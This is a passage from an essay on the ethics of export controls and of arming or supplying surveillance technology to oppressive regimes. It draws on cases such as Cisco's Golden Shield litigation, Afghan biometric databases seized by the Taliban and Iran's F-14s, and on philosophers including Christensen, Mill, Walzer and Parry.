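These replies all fail if a rival would supply the same goods at the same price and nobody could persuade it not to. Christensen offers another reply, arguing that arming a regime can harm its victims through what it conveys to them, whatever the regime does with the weapons.

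He distinguishes a conditional seller, who sells only if the sale probably won't make a difference, from an unconditional seller, who sells regardless. The unconditional seller is callous, but a conditional seller will often look just as bad to the regime's victims, who can't see anyone's intentions. They see a foreign state supplying the police who beat them, and can reasonably conclude that it doesn't care what happens to them.

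Christensen calls the resulting harm *expressed harm*. Someone suffers it when they reasonably perceive an act as showing too little regard for their interests or status, and feel insulted. The person who acted need not have that attitude. In one of his examples, two of Fay's colleagues have made homophobic comments to her. Carol, who knows the colleagues from church, declines Fay's birthday party because she'll be on holiday. If Fay reasonably takes this as a homophobic snub, she suffers an expressed harm even though Carol meant no insult. In another, Brenda fakes food poisoning to skip her stepmother's funeral and watch football. Her attitude is bad, but she causes no expressed harm because her family believes her.

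Legal theorists use a similar term, "expressive harm", for something different. An expressive harm requires the person causing it to actually have the attitude, and on one account it can occur even if the victim never finds out. Consequentialists have little reason to care about a harm that nobody experiences, but they can count an expressed harm as a loss of welfare because the victim's experience is part of it.

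The inconsequence argument could still permit an insult if it replaced one from another state. Sales may work this way, since if Britain sells the police a thousand canisters of tear gas, the United States doesn't sell them those canisters. But several states can offer tear gas at the same time, and Christensen argues that each offer is an additional insult. An invitation to an arms fair is also an additional insult, because no other state would have delivered it if the host hadn't. The British government has invited delegations from Bahrain, Oman, Qatar and Saudi Arabia to the fair that London hosts every two years.

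A consequentialist should accept that these insults are real harms, so a sale can make victims worse off even when another supplier is waiting. But that rarely settles whether the sale is wrong. Christensen assumes, for the sake of argument, that the sale creates no additional benefits, so even a slight insult is enough to condemn it. Actual sales pay wages and taxes, and he accepts that expressed harm isn't decisive once there are benefits to weigh against it. Each further insult may also add less harm. A prisoner who knows that four foreign governments have offered to supply his jailers may not feel much worse when he hears of a fifth, and many victims will never hear about the offers.

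The harm also doesn't fully support the conclusion. Since mainly the offers add up, a state could avoid most of the extra harm by filling orders quietly and not advertising. Christensen replies that there are strong independent reasons for openness about arms sales, such as exposing corruption. That may well be right, but then the objection to quiet sales rests on those reasons and not on expressed harm.

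He also suggests that Britain might have prevented the insult by giving a large share of its tear-gas proceeds to Hong Kong's democracy movement. A consequentialist might prefer that to refusing the sale. Anyone who finds the idea grotesque probably objects to helping the police at all, whether or not the protesters feel insulted.

### When an oppressive state faces a worse one

The best case for arming an oppressive state is that its people may need protection from someone worse. Christensen considers this argument in *Arming the Outlaws* (2019), where he calls oppressive or aggressive regimes "outlaw states". Such a state can be wrongfully attacked, and its people can benefit from its defence even if its rulers fight mainly to keep power. His example in The Conversation is Lend-Lease, through which the United States sent arms to the Soviet Union during the Second World War. Stalin's government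 was oppressive, but the arms helped the Red Army resist the Nazis, whose rule would have been more oppressive.

Under Christensen's conditions, the seller must reasonably expect the arms to reduce oppression overall, as they may when a more oppressive rival threatens to overthrow the regime. There must be no available alternative likely to turn out better. The seller must also consider that the regime could use the arms against its own people, pass them on, or lose them to looters, which is most likely in a crisis. Christensen thinks such situations are rare and that the transfer may be unjustifiable even then.

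Weapons are also difficult to take back. Christensen argues that a state supporting rebels with aircraft can recall its jets if the rebels start killing civilians, but a state that has sent them rifles can only stop sending more. Similarly, a regime that survives an invasion keeps the weapons that helped it survive.

These transfers can be allowed even though the heart transplant is forbidden, because the mother kills one person to save another, while the arms are meant to protect the same population that they endanger, much as surgery endangers the patient it's meant to help. But the arms may harm some members of that population and protect others. A dissident whom the police shoot with an imported rifle may live far from the village that the army saves. This is less of a problem for anti-aircraft missiles, which are useful against bombers but almost useless against a crowd, than for tear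 gas, which is mainly useful against crowds.

The third premise of the protective argument already covers what people lose by a restriction, including the means to defend themselves, so the argument doesn't need a special exception for these cases.

### From weapons to software and chips

People buy weapons to affect others, usually by hurting or threatening them. Christensen therefore thinks officials should presume that arming an outlaw state will do serious harm, unless the case shows otherwise. He contrasts weapons with pizza and novels, which people buy for their effect on themselves. Dual-use goods don't fit either description. A hospital and a secret police force may order the same server, so the seller can't presume much about harm from the product and has to consider who is buying it.

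The link to abuse is also longer for chips than for tear gas, because it runs through more people, any of whom could act differently. A single police officer may fire the canister that leaves a demonstrator choking, but a chip may contribute to an arrest only after a firm builds a data centre, engineers write the software, an official decides whom to look for, and officers find them.

A seller might be more closely connected to abuse if it designs its product for that purpose. Members of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sued Cisco Systems, an American maker of network equipment, in 2011, alleging that it had helped build Golden Shield, a surveillance system that officials used to identify, arrest and torture them. According to Oyez's summary, they contended that Cisco had designed and optimised the technology, and tailored its marketing, to support the persecution.

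In *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech*, Scheffer (2026) quotes the plaintiffs' account of officers who referred to information from the system while beating a woman with an electric baton. Scheffer, a former American ambassador for war crimes issues, had joined a brief supporting the plaintiffs. Cisco denied wrongdoing and said it doesn't customise products to facilitate repression, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win*.

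If Cisco customised its software as the plaintiffs claim, the software was morally closer to the baton than to an ordinary computer, even though networks have many innocent uses. Otherwise, Cisco was more like a firm that sells paper to a ministry that prints arrest warrants.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026) ended the federal case without settling those facts. The Court held, six to three, that courts can't create new rights to sue over violations of international law. It also held, eight to one, that a separate law on torture victims didn't allow the claim that two Cisco executives had aided torture (Minnesota Lawyer, 2026). Neither ruling implies that helping a torturer is morally acceptable. The majority suggested that the political branches might provide redress instead, and those branches can restrict exports.

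Christensen's four ways of contributing to repression don't all apply equally well to technology exports. Surveillance software clearly strengthens a government against its opponents, perhaps more than rifles do, because police can use it to identify the organisers of a march and arrest them the night before. But a regime can learn from almost any trade that others will cooperate with it. *Dealing with Dictators* reports that some scholars have argued that ordinary trade with dictatorships can entrench their rulers. If every contribution to a regime's survival counted as complicity, the duty would forbid selling wheat as well as weapons, which was the problem with Zohar's view.

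A workable duty therefore has to depend on how much and how directly an item contributes to abuse, and on what the seller knows. Selling phone-extraction tools to an abusive ministry is close to arming it. Selling chips to a university is much less like arming the state, unless the seller has learned that the police use them. These factors also affect expressed harm, since dissidents could reasonably feel insulted by an offer to sell their government software for tracking them, but hardly by an offer to sell it computers for payroll.

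The inconsequence argument depends on who else can supply a product, not on whether the product is a weapon. That is easy to establish for tear gas but much disputed for advanced chips.

### Refusals that save nobody

British licensing policy partly follows the logic of complicity, under which a refusal can be right even if it saves nobody. One of its criteria requires the government to refuse a licence if there's a clear risk that the buyer might use the items to commit or facilitate a serious violation of the laws of war, even if the buyer could get them elsewhere. In the F-35 case, the lower court said that suspending the exports would not remove the grave risk to life in Gaza. That is a strong objection to suspending them to protect people there, but a weak one to suspending them to avoid complicity.

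Sometimes the two reasons conflict. Suppose the police would fire live rounds at demonstrators if they ran out of tear gas. A seller who only wants to protect the demonstrators has a reason to supply the gas, but one who wants to avoid complicity may refuse, and more people may die. Critics could fairly object that the refusal puts the seller's clear conscience ahead of the demonstrators' safety. A defender might reply that the police are responsible for the shooting, and that a seller who always agrees to the lesser evil gives brutal regimes a reason to threaten something worse.

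The two reasons also justify different restrictions. Complicity gives a state a reason to control its own sales and those of its firms, but not to stop a Swiss company from selling a wholly Swiss product, because the state contributes nothing to that sale. Protection is a reason to stop the Swiss sale too, since the victims are no better off if their rulers buy from a Swiss company. The foreign direct product rule is an intermediate case for complicity. If a factory in Taiwan relies on American technology, the United States may contribute to what the factory makes, but probably less than if an American firm had made it.

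The two arguments also need different evidence. The protective case depends heavily on whether arms imports measurably increase repression, how many rival suppliers there are, and how easy smuggling is. The case for complicity depends more on what the seller knew about the buyer and how the item would help with the abuse. In both cases, officials have to decide before the buyer has used the item. If the ministry never misuses the phone equipment, its sellers have no wrong to share in, and a refusal would have protected nobody.

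## Judging abuse that has not yet happened

Export officials can judge an interior ministry by its record if it already tortures people it finds through their phones. When the feared abuse is years away, they have to predict who will rule, what that ruler will want and what the equipment will be able to do by then.

A ruler's intentions can depend on events outside his control. In June 1974, a journalist asked the Shah of Iran whether his country would have nuclear weapons, and he reportedly answered "without any doubt". Iranian officials then claimed he had said only that Iran might reconsider if other non-nuclear countries built them. The National Security Archive (2009), which publishes declassified American documents, includes the exchange in a collection on Iran's nuclear programme. In February 1976, the Shah told American negotiators that Iran had no reason to develop such weapons,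 according to the Office of the Historian's *Next Steps in Our Negotiation of a Nuclear Agreement with Iran*. He may have been sincere each time, and if he had not yet decided, even good intelligence could not have revealed what he would do.

People also find new uses for general-purpose tools. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, describe two researchers who took a drug-discovery program that normally penalised toxic molecules and made it reward them instead. Within a few hours on a 2015 laptop, the program listed over 40,000 toxins and predicted that some would be deadlier than known chemical weapons such as VX. If an official had asked about the program's intended use, the truthful answer would have been finding medicines.

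### Three kinds of buyer

A regime that already abuses similar tools is the easiest buyer to judge. Anderljung and Hazell note that China's government has used face recognition and other AI to persecute the Uyghurs in Xinjiang, which according to a UN report might constitute crimes against humanity. If the police there ordered better software, export officials would only have to predict that the abuse would continue. They would find it harder to tell whether refusing the export would make any difference.

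An illiberal regime that has never abused such tools is harder to judge, because its clean record may only mean that it has never owned any. Officials can look at how it uses the powers it already has, such as phone taps and informers, and whether its courts ever rule against the police. They can also look at the order itself, since a ministry that asks for software to sort faces by ethnicity probably plans to single out ethnic groups. But even with this evidence, reasonable estimates of the risk will often vary widely.

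When the buyer is a decent government that may fall, officials worry about whoever comes next. Refusing the sale is awkward because it implies that the seller expects a friendly government to lose power. Refusing could also make the government's fall more likely, if it needs the item to survive.

Afghanistan and Iran show what can happen when a trusted government falls, although Afghanistan's intelligence agency had long faced allegations of torture and Iran's Shah had run a notorious police state.

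### What the Taliban inherited

In 2016, the United States paid for a new personnel and payroll system for the Afghan army and police, known as APPS, to stop people collecting wages for soldiers who didn't exist. According to MIT Technology Review's *This is the real story of the Afghan biometric databases* (2021), APPS held about half a million records, each with at least 40 pieces of information. These included the names of a recruit's father, uncles and grandfathers, and of two tribal elders who had vouched for him. Someone who had worked on the system knew of no plan to delete the data, even if the Taliban took over.

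The Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, but accounts differ on whether they can read APPS. Human Rights Watch's *New Evidence that Biometric Data Systems Imperil Afghans*, which examines six such systems, quotes a UN employee who said the Taliban had access to every government system. It also cites a former government adviser, who said that ministry staff lost access to APPS a week before Kabul fell and that the staff believed the Americans had taken the servers out of the country. A Pentagon spokesman told MIT Technology Review that the data was safe but wouldn't say why.

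There is better evidence that the Taliban obtained American handheld scanners. The National Security Archive (2021) cites a report in which current and former American military personnel confirmed the seizures. Two others told Human Rights Watch that each device could store at least several thousand profiles. A former Afghan commander said the Taliban held him for twelve days and scanned his irises with one of the devices, telling him they would kill him if it showed he had been in the military, but it found no match. A judge said Taliban members had looked for her at her mother's address, which she believed was recorded only in the Supreme Court's payroll system.

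It's much less clear how many people the data has harmed. Human Rights Watch documented the killing or disappearance of 47 former members of the security forces in the first two and a half months, but the Taliban could have found many of them through neighbours or informers.

The danger was foreseeable, because many Afghans foresaw it. Five of the judges Human Rights Watch interviewed had hidden their profession when they registered for the electronic identity card, and a deputy commander had registered as a farmer. In 2016 and 2017, years before the government fell, journalists reported that Taliban fighters were using scanners to identify members of the security forces on buses and execute them.

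That doesn't show that donors should have refused to help with any of these systems. According to Biometric Update's *Afghanistan issues 18.3M digital IDs as returnees face documentation barriers*, Afghans need a national identity card for health care, education and work, and nearly 18.3 million have received the electronic version. Donors could have helped but collected less information (one police form asked for the recruit's favourite fruit) and planned how to destroy the data.

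### What the Islamic Republic inherited

The Shah of Iran bought 79 American F-14 fighters in the 1970s, along with missiles, training and ten years of spare parts, according to KIOS's *Airstrikes may have destroyed Iran's last F-14s, ending a long, strange saga* (2026). The hostile Islamic government that came to power in the 1979 revolution inherited these aircraft and much else.

The new government soon used American weapons at home. In August 1979, its Cobra helicopters fired rockets and machine guns over the Kurdish-held city of Saqqez, according to the wire report in the Iran Human Rights Documentation Center's *Kurdish insurgents hold Iranian Army at bay*. The Christian Science Monitor's *IRANIAN KURDS* describes air raids by Phantom jets the following year. But the Kurds were in armed rebellion and had captured government tanks, so this was partly an ordinary civil war. The Shah had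 also used the army to suppress the Kurds, and might have fired the same rockets if he had stayed in power.

In September 1980, Iraq invaded Iran, and the F-14s helped defend the country. By some estimates they shot down more than 160 Iraqi aircraft. If the United States had refused to sell Iran weapons because the Shah might fall, it would have spared the Kurds some attacks but left Iranians, including the Kurds, more exposed to Iraq.

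American officials did think about who might succeed the Shah. When he wanted to buy eight nuclear reactors, the State Department warned in 1974 that "an aggressive successor to the Shah" might want nuclear weapons in order to dominate the region. The department was worried about regional security, not about how a successor would treat Iranians. The Ford administration decided to negotiate conditions instead of refusing the sale. Under an agreement reached in 1978, Iran couldn't make plutonium from American material without Washington's consent, according to History News Network. The United States delivered the fighters, but the revolution effectively ended the reactor agreement before anyone could find out whether its conditions would have bound the new government.

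### A rough sum

These considerations can be put into a simple test, which is only an illustration. A state should withhold an item if

p × d × H > B

where p is the probability of abuse, d is the share of harm averted by withholding the item, H is the harm if the abuse happens, and B is the benefit the population forgoes. H and B have to be in the same units. Suppose p is 0.3 and B is 5.

| Share of harm averted (d) | Harm (H) | p × d × H | Result |
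|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 3 | Sell |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 30 | Withhold |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 3 | Sell |

In the last row the harm is grave, but a refusal would avert too little of it. A refusal breaks even when p × d × H = B, so d = B ÷ (p × H). That is 5 ÷ 300, or about 1.7%, when H is 1,000, and about 17% when H is 100. A restriction that averts only a small share of the harm can therefore be worthwhile against grave abuse, though nobody can measure that share accurately enough to tell 1% from 2%.

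For a decent government that may fall, p is the chance that it falls while the item still works, multiplied by the chance that its successor would then misuse the item. If those chances are 20% and 50%, p is 0.1. With d at 0.1 and H at 1,000, the total is 10, which still favours withholding.

But the sale itself might change the chance that the government falls. An army that pays soldiers who don't exist is weaker, so refusing to supply the Afghan payroll system might have helped the Taliban. Arms sales can also make a fall more likely. According to the Office of the Historian, the United States urged the Shah of Iran in the 1960s to pursue development and reform to guard against revolution, while he insisted on spending more of the country's oil money on weapons.

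The sum also combines gains and losses that often fall on different people. An Afghan judge in hiding could reasonably object that she never agreed to bear the risk of identity cards so that a returning refugee could see a doctor. If the export were refused, the refugee could similarly object to losing that care for the judge's safety.

Some people also think that rights can't be traded in this way. If B consisted of shorter passport queues for millions of people, enough small savings of time would outweigh the torture of a few hundred prisoners. Anyone who finds that unacceptable can still use the sum if they leave trivial benefits out of B. This doesn't help much when the benefit is medical treatment or protection from murder, because then there are important rights on both sides.

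A very large H causes a different problem. If H is 1,000,000, p is 0.001 and d is 0.01, the total is 10, so the state should withhold the item, even though this would prevent only one hundredth of an abuse that has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Since nobody can reliably tell a one in a thousand chance of a political catastrophe from a one in a million chance, someone who imagines a bad enough outcome can justify almost any restriction. A seller could justify almost any sale in the same way, by imagining that the item will lead to a cure for cancer.

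One partial remedy is to ignore probabilities unsupported by evidence such as a record of abuse or a specific account of how it would happen. Officials who do this will sometimes miss a real but unprecedented danger. Anderljung and Hazell suggest a better use for large estimates of harm, which is to justify spending more on designing a precise restriction. A large H would then be a reason to work harder on safeguards before considering a ban.

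### Delay and the value of waiting

The same calculation can cover a refusal that only delays a regime. Suppose a ministry would use the phone equipment for ten years and needs two years to find a substitute. If the abuse would be spread evenly over the ten years, refusing the sale prevents a fifth of it, so d is 0.2. The refusal prevents less if the ministry makes up for the delay afterwards.

American officials reasoned like this about nuclear weapons. In a December 1974 policy review, they concluded that even a partly effective strategy was worthwhile, though it might only be possible to delay the weapons' spread. The National Security Archive's *U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2025) reports that Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, thought proliferation inevitable but wanted to slow it.

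Waiting can also be worthwhile because the seller may learn whether the equipment will be abused. In the first row of the table, selling gives the population a benefit of 5 and an expected avoidable harm of 3, for a net gain of 2. Suppose there is a 30% chance that hardliners will win next year's election and certainly abuse the equipment, and a 70% chance that reformers will win and never abuse it. If waiting a year reduces the benefit from 5 to 4, and the seller then sells only to the reformers, the expected gain is 70% of 4, or 2.8. Waiting is therefore better than selling now, although selling now is better than never selling. Waiting remains the better choice as long as the delay reduces the benefit by less than about 2.1.

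Waiting helps only if the exporter learns something useful in the meantime. If the election won't show how the ministry would behave, waiting just deprives the population of a year of better policing. Some regimes may not show how they will use a tool until they have it.

Waiting makes most sense when a sale is harder to undo than a refusal, since a state that refuses this year can usually sell next year. How hard a sale is to undo depends on the item. After the revolution, the United States tried to stop Iran from getting parts for its F-14s. Iran smuggled some in and stripped other aircraft for more, but it kept only 20 to 30 flying during the war with Iraq, according to an analyst quoted by KIOS. Withholding parts wouldn't disable a database of iris scans, and the people it identifies can't change their irises.

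The worst irreversible harm would be entrenchment, where a regime becomes so secure that reform or overthrow is no longer realistic. Some people fear AI could allow this. There would then be no later government to correct the mistake. But refusing an export can also do permanent harm. If a patient dies for lack of a scanner, approving the export later doesn't help them, and a buyer who goes to another supplier may not come back. In the 1970s, State Department officials worried that if their terms were too strict, the Shah would buy his reactors elsewhere.

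### Why a refusal needs less evidence than a war

A state starts a preventive war to stop a threat that may arise years later. Defenders argue that waiting allows the threat to grow until it is much harder to defeat. Critics reply that the target hasn't yet done anything to lose its right not to be attacked, and that if forecasts could justify war, every frightened state would have reason to strike first. They also point out that such forecasts are often wrong. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because of weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

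Refusing a sale, like invading a country to prevent abuse, relies on a forecast, but a refusal does much less damage if the forecast is wrong. The population loses the benefit of the item for a while, whereas a mistaken invasion kills people and can't be undone. People also have a right not to be bombed, but they usually have no right to a particular foreign company's equipment.

A state can need far less evidence to justify refusing a sale than to justify an invasion. If d is 0.1, H is 1,000 and B is 5, refusing the sale is worthwhile once the probability of abuse exceeds 5%. An invasion that would avert half of the same harm but cause 400 units of harm itself would be worthwhile only if the probability exceeded 80%. This calculation leaves out whether the people killed in the invasion had a right not to be killed.

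Some of the objections to preventive war still apply to refusing exports. A 5% threshold would rule out sales to many governments, including some that would never have abused the item. If wealthy states refused everyone who might conceivably misbehave, poor countries with unstable governments would lose the most. Officials should therefore have evidence about the particular buyer, and export laws often require a certain level of risk before a sale is refused. The more forceful the restriction, the more evidence officials should have. A broad embargo that stops medicine from reaching hospitals can kill people, which makes it more like war than refusing to sell a single police tool is.

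### Proportionality and milder measures

The proportionality test compares a restriction with doing nothing, to judge whether it prevents enough harm to justify the damage it does. The milder-means test compares it with less damaging ways of preventing the same harm. Both tests are familiar from human rights law. For example, Human Rights Watch notes that the UN Human Rights Committee requires any interference with privacy to be proportional to its aim and necessary in the circumstances.

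Anderljung and Hazell apply similar ideas to restrictions on AI capabilities, which include limits on who can use a model and on the resources needed to build one. Nearly every attempt to stop misuse also hinders good uses, which they call the *Misuse-Use Tradeoff*. They assess it by multiplying two ratios. The *Value Ratio* is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The *Targetedness Ratio* measures how much the restriction reduces misuse compared with how much it reduces legitimate use. (They define this ratio the other way up in words, but their formula only makes sense if a higher number is better.)

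The product is the harm prevented divided by the benefit lost, so it exceeds 1 exactly when p × d × H exceeds B. Suppose the expected harm is 300, the legitimate uses are worth 10, and a ban would prevent 10% of the harm but half of the legitimate use. The Value Ratio is 30, the Targetedness Ratio is 0.2, and their product is 6. The ban is badly targeted, since it prevents a much larger share of the legitimate use than of the harm, but it still passes because the expected harm is so large.

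Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on capabilities are more likely to be warranted when the harm is large, when a restriction can be targeted, and when later measures don't work well enough. Later measures limit the damage once misuse has happened, or respond to it afterwards, for example by punishing whoever did it. They generally expect these measures to be better targeted, because people know more by then. For example, an official who licenses a chip doesn't yet know what its owner will compute, which a judge would know at a later trial.

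This preference for later measures is much weaker when the abuser is a foreign government. The police can arrest a fraudster who uses an AI model to cheat people, but nobody in the country can arrest interior ministry officials if the courts obey the ministry. Anderljung and Hazell make a related point when they explain American controls on chips for China partly by the American government's belief that it couldn't intervene later. So a state may have good reason to act early even though early restrictions are blunt.

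Acting early can also mean allowing a sale with conditions. Suppose a seller could supply the phone equipment with a tamper-proof log that goes to an independent monitor, and that this would prevent 8% of the abuse, compared with 10% for a ban. The log would cause the population 1 unit of harm, while the ban would cause 5. With p at 0.3 and H at 100, the ban prevents 3 units of harm but causes 5, so it does more harm than good. The log prevents 2.4 and causes 1, for a net gain of 1.4. With H at 1,000, the ban is slightly better, with a net gain of 25 compared with 23 for the log. A milder measure can therefore justify a sale with conditions when a ban would be disproportionate, but a ban can still be the better choice when the potential harm is greater.

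Safeguards against the fall of a decent government have to work without its successor's cooperation. A promise like the one in the 1978 nuclear agreement is only useful if the next government keeps it. Removing servers before the capital falls doesn't depend on the new rulers, and may have protected the Afghan payroll data. Relying on a contractor to stop maintaining the system is riskier, because the new rulers can punish its staff. The company maintaining one of the Afghan systems refused to keep it running, and a person familiar with the system told Human Rights Watch that the Taliban had detained two senior staff to make the company continue.

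It isn't clear that the United States has built such safeguards into its newer equipment. The US Army's new portable biometric scanners became ready for initial use in May 2026. According to Biometric Update's *US Army's new battlefield biometrics system raises security, data retention questions*, the commercial technology they are based on includes secure offline storage, but public records don't show which protections the Army has switched on, or whether anyone could disable a captured scanner that had no network connection.

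## Who may decide on behalf of a foreign people

The last premise of the protective argument is that the restricting state may act for foreign people who didn't choose it and can't vote it out. Even if export officials forecast abuse correctly and choose the mildest measure that works, critics could still complain that nobody in the importing country asked for their help. The obvious objection is that acting for these people is paternalistic, which is true of some restrictions but not others.

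### When protection is paternalistic

An act is paternalistic towards a person if it interferes, without her consent, with a choice that is hers to make, because someone else thinks this is good for her. A pharmacist who won't sell poison to a man who has threatened his wife isn't being paternalistic towards her, because she never chose to risk being poisoned. He would be paternalistic if she wanted the poison to kill rats and he refused to sell it because he thought she might hurt herself.

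Protecting someone from a third party can still be paternalistic if she has weighed the risk and accepted it. Suppose a shopkeeper knows that the police might use imported equipment to search her phone for signs of her brother's politics, but she accepts that risk because the equipment might help them find her son's murderer. A foreign official who refuses the export because he thinks she underestimates the danger to herself is being paternalistic towards her. If he refuses because the police would use the equipment on a student who organises marches, he makes her give up that help for someone else's sake. She may fairly object that this is too great a sacrifice, but he hasn't overruled her judgement about her own safety.

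In a population of millions, refusing an export will usually protect some people who want protection, burden others for the sake of that first group, and protect a few from a risk they would rather take. Only the treatment of the last group is paternalistic. A state can avoid relying on paternalism by not counting that group's protection as a benefit when it decides whether the restriction is worthwhile.

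In *Economic Statecraft*, Fabre gives a related answer about conditions on foreign aid. She points out that political communities are often divided, and that those who reject the conditions in the community's name may be powerful groups with their own interests. In that case, the conditions may strengthen vulnerable people against an elite. But she accepts that donors have often been arrogant, and have made mistakes because they ignored what local people knew. When people reasonably disagree about which policy would best fulfil human rights, she thinks donors should defer to the community they are trying to help.

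Barry doubts that this fits the rest of her theory, because someone can accept that a disagreement is reasonable and still think the other side is wrong. With exports, it is also hard to find someone to defer to, because the interior ministry can't be trusted to speak for the people whose phones it searches.

### Mill and Walzer on leaving peoples alone

Another objection is that a people as a whole has a right to work out its own politics, known as self-determination, and that outsiders who try to help may take that right away.

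In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), Mill asked whether a free country may help another people overthrow its rulers. He thought the answer was generally no if the rulers are native and have no foreign support, because outsiders can seldom be confident that they'll do any good. In his view, the only real test of whether a people is ready for free institutions is whether enough of them will face hardship and danger to win the fight for those institutions. He thought people grow attached to what they have fought for, and he expected that if foreigners gave them their freedom, some general or group of conspirators would soon take it away.

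This is an argument against invading the ministry's country, but it may also be one against selling to the ministry. Mill thought it so plainly wrong to help a government keep down its people that no writer in a free country needed to say so. He also considered any government that survives through foreign support a kind of foreign rule, and thought that helping its opponents only restored a balance that foreigners had upset. If the ministry depends on imported equipment to break up protest movements, refusing to sell it might be the way to avoid interfering in the country.

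A sale at full price, however, may not be foreign support in Mill's sense. He had in mind the Russian troops who helped Austria crush a revolt in Hungary. He also expected a people that wanted freedom to defeat any force its opponents could raise at home, even if those opponents controlled the public revenue. The ministry would be paying from that revenue. A subsidised sale is closer to Russia's help, because the seller's country contributes something of its own.

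Mill's principle applied only to "civilized" peoples, such as those of Christian Europe. He held that "barbarians" had no rights as nations, except a right to treatment that would prepare them to become nations. Anyone who uses his essay to defend self-determination today has to discard that part. Supporters of the protective argument also have reason to be careful, since a state that divides foreign peoples into those it trusts with technology and those it protects from their rulers could be repeating Mill's division.

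In *The Moral Standing of States*, the American philosopher Michael Walzer (1980) bases self-determination on respect for every political community. He was answering four critics of his book *Just and Unjust Wars* who, as he read them, thought that a tyrannical government with no moral claim on its subjects has no standing abroad either. Walzer agrees that such a government is illegitimate at home and that its subjects may rebel. But he argues that foreigners know too little about a country's history, loyalties and resentments to judge how its people regard their government, so they must presume a certain "fit" between people and government unless its absence is radically apparent.

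Walzer allows military intervention in three cases: when a nation within a larger state is in active revolt, when another power has already intervened in a civil war, and when a government massacres, enslaves or expels large numbers of its people. He excludes ordinary oppression because, by democratic standards, most states in history have been oppressive.

To separate self-determination from the damage that wars do, Walzer imagines that Sweden has a chemical that would painlessly turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats. In his example, Algeria's government is a repressive religious dictatorship with deep roots in the country's culture. He assumes that Swedish social democracy is far better, but he is certain that the Swedes shouldn't put the chemical in Algeria's water, because the Algerians' own religion and politics have value for them.

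One reply is that an unelected regime doesn't speak for its people. Walzer can accept this, because he thinks the right belongs to the community and the government is only its instrument. The reply works against a minister who calls an export ban an insult to his nation, but not against ordinary citizens who say the same thing. It also doesn't show that a foreign government speaks for them.

A better reply is that refusing to trade isn't intervention. Walzer says in a footnote that his arguments rule out outsiders determining another country's constitution, but not every use of diplomatic and economic pressure, though he admits the line is hard to draw. Cobden, in *Nonintervention*, rejected interference in another state's affairs even when it was meant to do good, but he was writing about interference by force. Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that trade is a social act, so what a seller does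 falls, in principle, within society's jurisdiction. A state can therefore say it is governing its own society when it controls its own exporters, but not when it stops a factory in Taiwan from selling to a Chinese customer.

Refusing to export a technology may sometimes help self-determination. In 1978, the Sandinista rebels in Nicaragua lost their first campaign against the Somoza government. Before they tried again in 1979, they negotiated a broader alliance and had to commit themselves to the kind of regime they would set up. Walzer argues that a foreign army that rescued them in 1978 would have cut this process short. A foreign company could also have cut it short by selling Somoza the means to identify everyone who took part in the talks. Walzer says that rebels with clear majority support need only that nobody helps the government.

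Surveillance exports also weaken one of his reasons for presuming a fit between a government and its people. He argues that soldiers and police come from families and villages, and won't fight for long unless the regime has some social support, so a regime that survives a rebellion must be accepted by part of the population. But if imported software allowed a few technicians to do the work of thousands of informers, the regime's survival would be weaker evidence of support. One order of phone equipment is unlikely to have that effect, so this objection is more relevant to technology that could replace much of a security service.

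### When the intended beneficiaries refuse

Suppose Angie is unjustly attacking Vicky, and Robert could stop her by force, but Vicky has clearly told him not to. Many people think Robert should not intervene. *Intervention and Consent* (Parry 2025) uses this case to explain why a population's wishes might matter to someone who wants to rescue it.

Refusal matters partly for practical reasons. People who oppose an intervention are likely to resist it, and they may know something the rescuers don't. But Vicky's refusal seems to matter even if she won't resist and knows nothing special. She might be a pacifist, or not want help from Robert, with whom she has a troubled history. Parry argues that this is because she has the authority to decide how others may defend her life. Individuals would have this authority even in a country too divided or oppressed for its people to govern themselves collectively.

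Refusing to export is different because it doesn't involve attacking anyone. Suppose instead that Robert owns a hardware shop, and Angie wants to buy a hammer to hit Vicky. Robert may refuse even if Vicky tells him to sell it, because her authority over her own life doesn't extend to his hammers. Similarly, a state doesn't need permission from the ministry's subjects to refuse to sell its own goods.

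After Vicky's refusal, however, Robert can't easily claim to be acting for her, though he can still say that he doesn't want to be complicit in the attack. Likewise, if the people whose phones the ministry would search clearly rejected the protection, a state couldn't use their safety to justify fining its exporters, let alone stopping a foreign firm.

Populations are seldom unanimous. In a case that Parry adapts from Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman, a kidnapper is torturing five members of a religious group. Four of them refuse rescue because they believe in nonviolence, but the fifth wants it. Most people think a passer-by may shoot the kidnapper, because the four have no right to decide that the fifth must go on being tortured. Helen Frowe concludes from such cases that consent shouldn't be a separate condition of humanitarian intervention, because somebody in any real population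 will want to be rescued and the condition would always be met.

Parry, who developed his own account in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* (2017), thinks the four refusals still matter. He changes the case so that Rachel can stop the kidnapper only with a grenade that might injure Billy, an innocent bystander. Saving five people might justify the risk to Billy. But the benefit of saving someone counts for less if they refuse rescue, and saving the one person who wants it may not be enough to justify the risk. Similarly, the danger to Billy counts for less if he agrees to take it.

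The same method can be added to the comparison of harm and benefit in export decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that refusing an export would spare each of 100 dissidents 10 units of harm but harm each of 600 crime victims by 1 unit. For simplicity, suppose also that the benefit doesn't count at all for anyone who rejects the protection, and that the loss doesn't count at all for anyone who accepts it.

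| Views of those affected | Benefit that counts | Cost that counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has expressed a view | 1,000 | 600 | Withhold |
| 50 dissidents reject the protection | 500 | 600 | Sell |
| 50 dissidents reject it, but 200 crime victims accept their loss | 500 | 400 | Withhold |

No fixed share of the population has to agree. A few refusals can make a restriction unjustified when its benefit only slightly exceeds its cost, but when the benefit is much greater, helping the minority who want the restriction may justify it even if most people are opposed. Parry concedes that critics may find both results hard to accept.

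Bowen, in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other Defense, and Consent*, argues that individual refusals still affect how soldiers may fight a war after enough people have agreed to it. Similarly, a state might refuse to sell the phone equipment to the ministry but allow a sale to an independent laboratory in a province where most people want it.

### Whose agreement would count

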